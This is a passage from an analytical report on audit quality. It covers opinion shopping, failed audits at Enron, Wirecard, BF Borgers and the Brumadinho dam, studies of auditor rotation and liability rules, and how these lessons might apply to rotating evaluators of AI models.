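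| A | 60% | 40% | Switches | Yes |
| B | 5% | 8% | Switches | No |
| C | 5% | 8% | Stays | Yes |

Company A may well get another unfavourable opinion after switching. A simple before-and-after comparison would then show no improvement, even though switching had cut the risk of an unfavourable opinion by 20 percentage points. Company C also serves its own interest by keeping an auditor who is likely to be lenient, but the older studies ignored companies that kept their auditors.

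Lennox found that companies with more to gain from switching were significantly more likely to dismiss their auditors. By this method, 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, were opinion shopping. Switching cut these companies' chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points. In the other dismissals, switching raised the chance by about 2 points, which helps explain why earlier researchers saw no overall improvement.

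Other evidence fits this interpretation. The 142 suspected shopping dismissals came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others, as if managers had waited to see what opinion the auditor was likely to give. Where the company had an audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit), the committee approved only 38% of the suspected shopping dismissals but 65% of the others. Independent members were also more likely to leave a committee that disapproved of opinion shopping.

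Lennox's 17% includes every dismissal in which the predicted chance was lower with a new auditor, however small the difference and whatever the managers' motives. A company that wanted a cheaper audit could be included by luck. The model also leaves out some of what auditors know. If some companies changed auditors just as their prospects were improving, their new auditors would be right to give better opinions.

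Later researchers have applied the method elsewhere. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm. An earlier study of China had found shopping between partners as well. Newton, Persellin and colleagues, in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, found that companies also shopped successfully for the separate opinions that American auditors give on internal controls, mainly where audit firms faced strong competition.

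Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012. The study found that opinion shopping continued after the post-Enron reforms and was associated with a higher risk of audit reporting failures. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) concludes that investors probably bear the cost.

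Some companies switch for good reasons. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One* describes a study of companies that moved from one office of an audit firm to another. Going-concern opinions improved after these moves, and the companies tended to choose larger offices with relevant expertise. The researchers concluded that the companies mostly wanted better information.

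### Why the studies disagree

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so each study uses a proxy, and the proxies measure different things. Unusual accruals may indicate manipulation or just fast growth. A missing going-concern warning can help measure how well the auditor judged one risk, but not whether the company's sales were real. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "audit quality" without contradicting each other.

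Companies also choose their auditors and what to buy from them. A fast-growing company might need more consulting and also have larger accruals, which would make consulting look harmful even if it had no effect on the audit. The bias can also make an audit firm look better than it is. A cautious firm may refuse risky clients, and its record will then look good however it treats the clients it accepts. Researchers adjust for the differences they can measure, but only random assignment, as in Gujarat, accounts for the ones they can't.

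Finally, outsiders don't normally see the errors that auditors correct before publication. If one auditor finds ten misstatements and gets them all corrected, and another finds none because there are none, both sets of published accounts are accurate. Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* (2016) used confidential Chinese data on profits before and after the audit, and found that the auditors' corrections made reported profits more reliable. Studies that count only public failures leave out this benefit.

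### What audits are worth to lenders

Lenders have money at stake, so the interest they charge gives some idea of whether they find audits useful. Small private American companies generally don't have to be audited, so researchers can compare those that are with those that aren't. *The Value of Auditor Assurance* (Blackwell, Noland and Winters, 1998) examined 212 bank credit lines and found that audited companies paid interest rates about 0.25 percentage points lower. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a much bigger sample of private companies and found a difference of about 0.69 points, or about $6,900 a year on a $1 million loan.

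Minnis also found that lenders relied more on the figures in audited accounts when setting interest rates, and that accruals in those accounts better predicted future cash flows. This suggests the audit made the numbers more informative. But sound companies may be more willing to pay for an audit, and would get cheaper loans even without one.

A 2004 change in British law helps to separate these explanations. It raised the size limit below which private companies could go without an audit. *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) followed companies that had previously been required to have one. Those that kept the audit tended to get better credit ratings afterwards, although they were doing nothing new, and those that dropped it tended to get worse ones. Credit raters learned from the choice itself, which they couldn't see while audits were compulsory. The improvement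 therefore reflects which companies volunteer for an audit more than how well auditors do the work.

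## Case reports of failed audits and certificates

Company records can show that an audit opinion was wrong, but they seldom show what the auditor knew when signing it. After a large enough collapse, investigators can find out by reading the auditor's e-mails and files and questioning the staff. Their reports are good evidence of how opinions go wrong, but not of how often, because investigators pick audits that failed. Other auditors may earn large consulting fees or accept a document they should have checked without attracting attention, because the accounts happen to be right. Investigators also know the outcome, so the warning signs look plainer to them than they did to the auditor.

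### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given its annual accounts clean opinions. A few weeks before the bankruptcy, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million and had left large debts off its books.

Enron used partnerships that it treated as independent, although its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran some of them. If an Enron investment fell from $100 million to $60 million, a partnership that had promised to cover such losses would owe Enron $40 million. Enron would count that debt as an asset and report no loss. But these partnerships' main asset was Enron shares, which Enron had supplied, so when the share price fell in 2001 they couldn't pay. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, found that such deals had raised Enron's reported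 earnings by almost $1 billion in the year to September 2001. The last accounts that Andersen audited covered only part of that year.

According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2002), Enron's auditor, Andersen, told the company's audit committee in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits". Andersen had also proposed corrections to the 1997 accounts that would have cut Enron's $105 million profit by $51 million. Enron didn't make them, and Andersen signed the accounts anyway, reasoning that the corrections were immaterial relative to Enron's profit in a normal year.

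In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. An internal e-mail about the meeting mentions concerns about the partnerships, and that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. A week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures and would sign off. Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters that March.

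Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) puts Andersen's fees for work related to the partnerships at $5.7 million. Andersen's auditors were therefore checking accounting that their own firm had advised on. This does not prove that the fees affected anyone's judgment. Andersen's partners may have sincerely believed that the accounting was aggressive but within the rules, as the psychologists would expect.

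Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities in its audits of Enron, and had not told the board about its concerns over the company's controls. Andersen called the report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame away from the board. That criticism was partly fair, since Enron's board commissioned the report and Winokur, who co-wrote it, was a longstanding director. Andersen (2002) also argued that poor business decisions by Enron's executives and board caused its collapse. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge that the accounts hid the results of those decisions.

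People outside the audit raised concerns about Enron. Journalists and investors betting against its shares had been asking how the company made its money, and in August 2001 an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the partnerships.

That autumn, Andersen staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. The firm disclosed this itself, according to a US House of Representatives hearing record (2002). Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies in August. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The criminal case concerned the destruction of documents, not the audit opinions, so it is hard to know how much of Andersen's collapse was a penalty for bad auditing.

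### Wirecard and EY

EY gave clean opinions to Wirecard, a German payments company, for almost a decade. In its accounts, half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit came from partners in Asia that supposedly processed payments on its behalf. In June 2020 Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion in cash linked to this business did not exist, and it filed for insolvency soon afterwards. Its administrator later found that the Asian business probably hadn't existed either, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

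An auditor normally checks a company's cash by writing to its bank, which replies directly to the auditor. Wirecard said that a trustee held cash for it in Singapore accounts. EY relied on letters from the trustee and Wirecard's Asian partners to confirm the balances, but anyone involved in the fraud could have written such letters.

The deception nearly failed in March 2016, when the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich didn't coordinate. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes how the trustee made a statement that Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain. He then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. Critics ask why EY didn't request documents directly from the Singapore bank, OCBC. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, but a trustee who held the money could presumably have authorised the bank to answer.

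Alexander Geschonneck of KPMG, a rival audit firm, led a special investigation of Wirecard that ended in April 2020. He told German members of parliament that for 2016 to 2018 there were no bank documents for the accounts, and that his team's checks were "not rocket science", the NZ Herald reported.

EY changed its approach in early 2020, after learning that Wirecard had moved the trust accounts to the Philippines. An EY partner testified that the auditors asked Wirecard to prove the money was there by transferring €440 million in four instalments, a test it couldn't pass with forged letters (The National, *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard*). Wirecard kept postponing the payments, and senior managers at the banks then admitted that the statements confirming the accounts were "spurious". EY alerted the financial regulator and refused to sign the 2019 accounts. EY helped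 to expose the fraud, but by then Financial Times journalists had been questioning Wirecard's accounts for years.

The German parliament appointed another auditor, Martin Wambach, to examine EY's work. His team searched 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including 40,000 e-mails. The Irish Times reports that Wambach found that in its 2014 to 2016 audits, EY missed signs of possible fraud and accepted executives' spoken assurances on key questions. The data EY used for 2018 was not detailed enough to check individual transactions in Asia. EY maintains that it was deceived and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith.

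The parliamentary committee went further, concluding that EY could have identified the fraud and that ignorance of the business was no excuse, because an internal EY memorandum from March 2016 described the Asian business accurately. These passages come from European Investors-VEB's *German Wirecard parliamentary inquiry commission*. The group is suing EY, so it had reason to pick the most damaging ones.

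Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in EY's 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard. It barred EY from taking on listed companies as new audit clients in Germany for two years and fined the firm and five current or former employees up to €500,000 each. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), the regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently.

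Investors are still trying to recover their losses from EY, which is solvent, unlike Wirecard. In February 2025 a Bavarian court kept EY out of a combined "model case" about false information given to investors, because Wirecard's managers had published the accounts and EY had not. *Wirecard-Skandal* (Knauth, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Federal Court of Justice had rejected the investors' appeals. They can still sue EY for breaching its duties as an auditor. The law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) reports that, in a separate case, the same court ruled that judges should not have suspended a bank's lawsuit against EY to wait for the model case. *Wirecard* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the verdict in the criminal trial of Wirecard's former executives is expected on 14 January 2027.

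### BF Borgers

Unlike Andersen and EY, BF Borgers, a small American firm, often only pretended to carry out audits. In May 2024 the American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with deliberate failures in audits and reviews that companies had used in more than 1,500 filings. The SEC found that at least 75% of the filings it covered relied on work that broke PCAOB standards. On Borgers' instructions, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new. Some of the papers described planning meetings that never took place.

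BF Borgers stated in its opinions that it had followed PCAOB standards. That statement was false even where the client's accounts were accurate. Where the firm did no testing, its clean opinions reassured readers without providing any evidence that the accounts were accurate.

Even without access to the files, a reader could have noticed that Borgers's workload was oddly large. King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) reports that he was the firm's only audit partner. The filings covered 30 months, so he was responsible for about 50 a month, or more than two every working day.

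The SEC also accused BF Borgers of lying to clients about the quality of its work, so the case looks more like cost-cutting than a favour to clients. The auditors in Gujarat who made up pollution readings saved money in a similar way. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent suspensions, without admitting or denying the findings. The firm's clients had to find new auditors.

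### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. The dam belonged to the mining company Vale. Four months earlier TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company that Vale had hired, had declared it stable.

Engineers measure stability with a factor of safety, the strength of a structure divided by the load on it. At a factor of 1, the structure is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly starts to flow like a liquid. The recommended minimum was 1.3. Engineers hired by Vale's lawyers later concluded that liquefaction had caused the collapse.

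Brazilian investigators obtained a May 2018 e-mail in which a TÜV SÜD engineer expected the dam to fall short of 1.3. He wrote that, strictly speaking, TÜV SÜD could not sign the declaration in that case, but that Vale would pressure it to. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD employees switched to faulty calculation methods instead of refusing to sign, and Vale largely ignored TÜV SÜD's recommendations. TÜV SÜD denies wrongdoing.

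TÜV SÜD says the declaration described the dam's condition at the time, and points to the comprehensive report that came with it. Its chief executive told Reuters that nobody knew what had happened at the dam after September 2018, and that heavy equipment or explosions nearby might have contributed (Engineering News, *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*). Such disturbances could explain how a stable dam became unstable, but a safety factor of 1.09 already left very little margin. Someone who read only the word "stable" could not tell whether the dam's safety factor was 1.09 or 1.5.

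No outsider exposed the problem before the dam collapsed. TÜV SÜD has since stopped assessing dams. In 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged TÜV SÜD and Vale with environmental crimes and 16 executives with aggravated homicide, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit* (2020). Both companies dispute the claim that senior officials knew the dam was unsafe.

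More than 1,400 claimants are also seeking R$3.2 billion from TÜV SÜD in Munich. In *Brumadinho case moves forward* (2026), their lawyers at Pogust Goodhead announced hearings for May 2026. That same month, Munich prosecutors said they expected to finish a criminal investigation by early 2027. Until the courts rule, the claim that TÜV SÜD gave in to pressure remains an allegation, though the e-mail supports it.

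### Security certificates

Companies that buy AI services often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the supplier's security controls. Others ask for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these documents, of inventing evidence and drafting conclusions that auditors signed without proper testing (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

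According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve disputes the accusations and says the reports resemble each other because they follow standard templates. Some clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, have announced they are leaving. In May, Chio (2026) still described the claims as allegations in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

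Similar wording is weak evidence, because honest audit opinions also follow a template. Records showing whether the auditors examined the clients' systems would be much stronger evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the documents may bear the liability if the certificates are flawed.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Most likely cause | Check that could have exposed the problem |
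| --- | --- | --- |
| Enron | Pressure to keep a valuable client | Review by accountants whom Enron could not get removed |
| Wirecard | Weak procedure | Writing to the bank, or asking for a test transfer |
| BF Borgers | Little or no real testing | Inspection of the working papers |
| Brumadinho | Pressure, if the allegations are right | Publication of the calculated factor of safety |

Better tests would have made the most difference at Wirecard, where one reply from the bank might have ended the fraud years earlier. They would have helped much less at Enron, because Andersen already had the worrying information and its own specialist had objected. The allegations about Brumadinho resemble the Enron case.

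Investigators can easily spot weak procedure in the files, such as a missing bank letter. They can find evidence of pressure only if someone wrote it down, as people did at Andersen and TÜV SÜD. EY's auditors may also have felt pressure to keep Wirecard happy, so weak procedure may not fully explain that case.

Narrow scope was not the main cause of any of these failures, although TÜV SÜD's defence rests partly on it. These cases may be unrepresentative, because investigators have little reason to write a report on an audit if the auditor checked the accounts properly and the company then failed for some other reason. Narrow scope could be a bigger problem in AI assurance, because developers change their models often. Readers could rely on an outdated report even though an investigator would find nothing wrong in the evaluator's files.

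## Studies of rotation rules

After an accounting scandal, lawmakers often limit how long an auditor can stay with the same client. Under partner rotation, the partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after a set number of years, but the client keeps the same firm. Under firm rotation, the client must hire a different firm. After Enron, the United States cut the limit for partners from seven years to five. In 2014 the European Union decided that listed companies must periodically change firms as well.

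Supporters of rotation expect a new auditor to take a fresh look at figures the previous one had grown used to. They also expect an auditor who will soon leave to form weaker ties with the client's managers and to clear up anything embarrassing before a successor reads the files. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business, so the first year costs more and the auditor may miss more. In the economic model, rotation can leave incentives unchanged because it equally shortens the time an auditor can profit from each client. In laboratory markets, however, rotation made auditors less willing to favour managers.

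Changing only the partner should have smaller benefits and smaller drawbacks than changing the whole firm. Less knowledge is lost because the new partner inherits the firm's staff, methods and files. But the new partner still works for the firm that collects the fee, and correcting a colleague's mistake could damage that firm's reputation.

### Studies of tenure

The simplest studies compare auditors who are new to a client with those who have been there for years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) cites two American studies from 2002. One found more audit failures in the early years of an engagement, and the other found lower quality in the first two or three years. If new auditors do worse work, rotation is harmful because it creates more early years. Studies of individual partners disagree more. *On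 the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) lists some in which quality rose the longer a partner stayed, some in which it fell, and one in which it rose and then fell.

These comparisons are unreliable because companies decide when to change auditors, and those that change are often already in trouble. In American data analysed by Gipper and colleagues, auditors were about 7 percentage points more likely than usual to report a serious weakness in a company's internal controls in the year before it changed audit firms. A new firm that inherits such clients will have a worse record even if its work is just as good. Early changes of partner have the same problem. When an audit firm replaced a partner early for no obvious reason, PCAOB inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely to have found a severe fault in that partner's last audit.

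A rule that sets the date of the change in advance removes most of this problem, because neither the client nor the auditor chooses the timing.

### Changing the partner

The clearest evidence for partner rotation comes from China, where researchers have had access to confidential records of companies' profits before and after the audit. If managers report a draft profit of 10 million yuan and the audited figure is 8 million, the auditor has made them remove 2 million. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors made such adjustments significantly more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

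The first-year increase seems to come from new partners looking at the accounts afresh. The last-year increase suggests that departing partners didn't want their successors to find mistakes. Managers might instead have drafted worse accounts in those two years, but it is hard to see why they would do so around a change of partner.

The effect of partner rotation in China varied by province. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed companies and found that audits improved in the three years after a forced change of partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with less developed legal systems and many competing audit firms. They found no improvement where the legal system was more developed or a few large firms dominated the market.

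Chinese partners could also return to a client after two years away, whereas American partners must wait five. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, those who returned tended to treat their old clients more favourably. Clients whose auditors had made large adjustments just before the two years ran out were more likely to get their old partner back.

Partner rotation was harder to study in the United States, because companies did not have to disclose partners' names until 2017. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found some of the names in published letters between companies and the securities regulator. After a change of partner, new misstatements were as frequent as before, but companies found and announced more errors in their past accounts. They also recorded larger allowances against future tax savings they might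 never be able to use.

Those findings are compatible. Suppose a new partner takes over in 2012 and notices that the 2010 accounts overstated sales. The company announces a restatement in 2012, which is a benefit of the fresh look. But the 2012 accounts may contain a new error that the partner misses, in which case readers of the latest opinion are no better protected than before.

The largest study, by Gipper and colleagues, used the PCAOB's confidential data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data cover 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of which were required by the five-year limit. Compared with a partner's third year, fees in the first year were about 1.2% lower, audit hours were about 1.5% higher, and restatement announcements were 1.4 percentage points more frequent. Otherwise, the measures of audit quality did not vary with the partner's tenure. The sample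 was large enough to detect a yearly change in unusual accruals as small as 0.09% of a company's assets, so the study is unlikely to have missed a sizeable effect on accruals.

One possible reason is that five years is too short for partners to grow complacent. Another is that audit firms prepare for the change. At large clients, total partner hours rose in the outgoing partner's final year while the lead partner's own hours fell, which suggests that the successor was already working on the audit and learning the client's business. This preserves knowledge of the client, but a successor trained by the outgoing partner may also bring a less fresh perspective.

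Two smaller American studies found signs of harm. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, by Litt, Sharma and colleagues, found lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years. CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) describes a study by Kuang and co-authors, who searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 changes of partner that the five-year limit had clearly caused. Audits did not improve afterwards, and there was some evidence that material misstatements became more common. The researchers rightly urge caution, because if 3% of accounts contain such a misstatement, 171 first years would produce only about five.

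Researchers also disagree about the cost. Gipper and colleagues found a small drop in fees after a partner change, but *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports significantly higher fees and later audit reports, especially at larger clients and at audit firms outside the Big Four.

### Changing the firm

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since 1975, which makes it the best place to study the long-term effects. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new firms charged 16% less than normal in the first year but worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Later fees more than made up for the discount, and outgoing firms charged 7% extra in their final year.

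The outgoing firms did not reduce their effort, but the quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) likewise found that auditors were most cautious in the last three-year term before they had to leave. That could be because they knew the company better by then, or because another firm was about to see their work. If the second explanation is right, part of the benefit of rotation appears before the change, and a study that credits the good final years to long tenure will underestimate that benefit.

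Since 2006 Italy has also made partners change after six years (later seven), so Horton and colleagues could compare the two kinds of rotation there, using data from 2006 to 2012. After a change of partner, signs of possible profit manipulation, such as unusual accruals, were 26% to 36% smaller. Changing the firm brought no further improvement. Share prices also tracked reported profits more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before.

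These results might mean that firm rotation is unnecessary, because a new firm's unfamiliarity with the client cancels out the benefit of a new partner. But Horton and colleagues point out that partner rotation may work in Italy only because a rival firm will eventually inspect the files, which gives a new partner a strong reason to correct a colleague's mistakes. The American results fit this second explanation, since partners in the United States have to rotate but firms don't, and little improves when the partner changes. Italy has never had partner rotation alone, so nobody can compare the two systems directly.

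South Korea has tried mandatory firm rotation twice. The first rule, from 2006, required companies to change audit firms every six years. Kwon, Lim and Simnett found no significant change in unusual accruals when companies had to switch, but audit fees and hours rose, even at companies that had not switched (*The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*). According to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect*, the rule ended in 2010, as South Korea adopted international accounting standards and critics complained of double regulation.

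After a large fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo was discovered in 2015, South Korea introduced a stronger rule. Since 2019, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one appointed by the regulator for the next three. Unlike ordinary rotation, this takes the choice of successor away from the client. Kim and Kim found that the rule was associated with less earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profits between years to make results look steady. But the Korean Accounting Association, in research for the regulator, found that the rule and two other reforms introduced with it had minimal effects, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*.

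The average audit fee of a listed Korean company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*. The appointment rule can't be the whole cause of the increase, because one of the other reforms set standard audit hours.

The European Union's rule took effect in June 2016. The original proposal would have made companies change audit firms every six years. The final version allows ten years, and another ten if the company invites other firms to bid. A company can therefore keep the same firm for 20 years, more than twice the Italian limit, so the Italian results are only a rough guide to the European rule's effects.

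### Why the United States stopped at partners

After the financial crisis, the PCAOB considered requiring firm rotation. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted to bar the board from requiring it, and in early 2014 the PCAOB dropped the idea under what Horton and colleagues call political pressure.

Audit firms had argued that rotation would raise costs and lead to more errors, because each new firm would have to learn the client's business from the beginning. Large American companies are also harder to learn than Italian ones. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* reports the Italian researchers' warning that a rule in the United States might fundamentally change how accounting firms are organised. Supporters, including European regulators, answered that investors would trust an auditor more if it could not keep the client indefinitely.

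Opponents of firm rotation have the better evidence on cost. But most of these studies measure quality by accruals or ordinary restatements, while firm rotation is mainly meant to expose the rare large fraud that a comfortable auditor has missed for years. A new audit firm at Wirecard would have had to confirm the cash for itself. More frauds surfaced when Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors at once, but journalists and regulators were examining those companies too, so the new auditors may not deserve most of the credit.

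### Fewer firms to choose from

Rotation should help the current auditor's competitors by forcing it to give up its place, but a big multinational may have few bidders because only the four largest firms can readily audit it. If one of them has to leave and another can't take the job because it designs the company's tax schemes or computer systems, only two can bid. The company can end the consulting work early so that a third firm can bid, but this requires planning years ahead.

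With so few bidders, the winner can charge more. Gerakos and Syverson (2015), cited in a student thesis by Pallis, estimated that firm rotation would raise American audit fees by about $750 million. Where many firms compete, bidders may instead offer a low first-year fee and then cut back on the work. The Italian firms discounted their fees but worked longer hours, so the discount did not obviously make those audits worse.

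Directors at a meeting described in Tapestry Networks' *Audit firm retendering and rotation* worried that falling fees would eventually reduce competition. Bidding is expensive, and a smaller firm that seldom wins may stop trying. The largest firms can then exchange clients among themselves. The Chinese finding that partner rotation had no effect in markets dominated by a few large firms is another reason to expect little from firm rotation in such markets, although it concerns partners, not firms.

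### Rotating AI evaluators

AI assurance has even fewer firms to rotate. An evaluator of the most capable models needs rare technical skills, secure computers and the developer's permission to look inside its systems. If only three organisations qualify and one already sells the developer other services, a rule that removes the current evaluator leaves only one candidate. Evaluators would also soon return to developers they had worked for before, as the Chinese partners did.

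Learning a developer's systems also takes time, though some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A company's ledger changes little from year to year, but a developer may replace its leading model several times within a five-year term, and an evaluator's experience with the old model may be of little use for testing the new one. Rotation would waste the evaluator's knowledge of the developer's internal tools, security and staff, which stays useful for longer.

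Because AI models are replaced quickly, evaluators also have less reason to fear that a successor will expose their mistakes. A new financial auditor has to look at some of the old auditor's figures, because last year's closing balances are this year's opening balances. A new AI evaluator could go straight to the latest model and never discover that the previous evaluator had missed a danger in an earlier one. A rotation rule for AI would work better if the incoming evaluator had to repeat some of the outgoing evaluator's tests on the same version of the model.

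A second evaluator could do this every year without anyone having to leave. Some companies already have joint audits, in which two firms divide the work and sign one opinion. But *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) shows in an economic model that pairing a large firm with a small one can make the evidence worse, because each may rely on the other's effort. A second evaluator that repeats part of the work and reports separately has less opportunity to rely on the first, and any disagreement between them becomes visible.

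Suppose an evaluation takes 1,000 hours a year, plus 400 in an evaluator's first year to learn the developer's systems. Changing evaluators every four years adds an average of 100 hours a year. Adding a second evaluator that repeats a fifth of the work adds 200 hours a year, plus its own learning time. This takes more time than changing evaluators, but the second evaluator checks every model instead of only those released around a handover.

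| | Change the lead evaluator | Change the organisation | Add a second evaluator for part of the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge lost | Little, if the successor shadows first | Much | None |
| Effect on the tie to the developer | Weakens personal ties but not the organisation's financial interest | Weakens both, unless the organisation expects to return | Leaves it in place but makes a false report easier to expose |
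| Qualified organisations needed | One | At least two, at different times | Two at once |
| Closest evidence | Gains in China and Italy, few in the United States | Higher costs and little measured gain in Italy and South Korea | Backchecks in Gujarat, combined with other reforms |

Changing the lead evaluator, with a long ban on returning, is cheap enough to try now. Changing the organisation makes more sense once there are more qualified ones to choose from, but it may not be enough by itself. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, but the plants chose the next auditor and nobody repeated the measurements, and false reports were still common.

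## Studies of auditor liability

Liability rules make an auditor pay damages for a bad opinion. In the reporting condition from the economic models, these damages are part of L, the penalty an auditor faces if its silence is discovered. The size of L depends on who can sue, what they have to prove and how much money the auditor has.

### Who can sue

The client can sue the auditor because they have a contract. But the client's own managers may have caused the misstatement, so a claim may have to wait until new managers or a bankruptcy administrator takes over.

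Most investors who sue auditors in the United States use Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. Talley (2006), in *Cataclysmic Liability Risk Among Big Four Auditors*, explains that they have to show that the auditor knowingly or recklessly made a false statement and that it caused their losses. They needn't have read the accounts. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have presumed that a share's price reflects public information, so an investor who relied on the price also relied on the accounts. Investors who bought securities in a public offering can sue more easily under Section 11. They don't have to show what the auditor knew, although the auditor can defend itself by proving that it took proper care.

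An auditor's recklessness is hard to show in court. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) describes the case of ZST Digital Networks, which reported a profit to American regulators and a loss to Chinese ones. Investors argued that its auditor had been reckless to give the American accounts a clean opinion, but the court found their case insufficient. Another lawsuit involved PwC's client Doral, which had overstated its pre-tax income by about $920 million. The judge dismissed the claim against PwC, finding it more plausible that Doral had duped its auditor along with everyone else.

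Lenders and other readers who sue an auditor usually have to rely on negligence law, which in the United States varies by state. Suppose an auditor knows that a client will show its accounts to Bank A. Under the narrowest rule, from a 1931 New York case, Bank A can sue but a bank unknown to the auditor cannot. Most states adopted a wider rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. If the auditor knew that the client was seeking a bank loan, whichever bank made it could sue. According to Financier Worldwide's *Accountants' liability*, the reader must still have relied on the information with good reason. A few states, starting with New Jersey in 1983, went further and let any reasonably foreseeable reader sue, such as a supplier who later gave the client credit. England is much stricter about who can sue. In 1990 its highest court ruled that auditors owe no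 duty of care to investors who use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

### Ways to limit what auditors pay

When an auditor loses a lawsuit, its insurance pays first, followed by the firm's assets. HKICPA, Hong Kong's accountancy institute, explains that in an ordinary partnership the claimant can then pursue every partner's personal wealth, even if they never dealt with the client. A limited-liability partnership (LLP) protects the personal wealth of partners who did nothing wrong.

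Lawmakers can also reduce the amount the audit firm owes. In a hypothetical case, investors lose $100 million, the company is bankrupt, and a court finds the auditor 20% responsible. The firm has $50 million in insurance and assets.

| Rule | What the firm owes | Who covers the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability, ordinary partnership | $100 million | All partners |
| Joint and several liability, LLP | $100 million | Only the negligent partners |
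| Proportionate liability | $20 million | No shortfall |
| Cap of $10 million | $10 million | No shortfall |

In 1995 Congress introduced proportionate liability for auditors and others who had not knowingly taken part in a securities fraud. It also required investors to present strong evidence of fraud at the start of a case, before they could demand the auditor's internal documents. This is hard for outsiders, and Talley notes that many now wait for the securities regulator, which does not have this difficulty, to act first.

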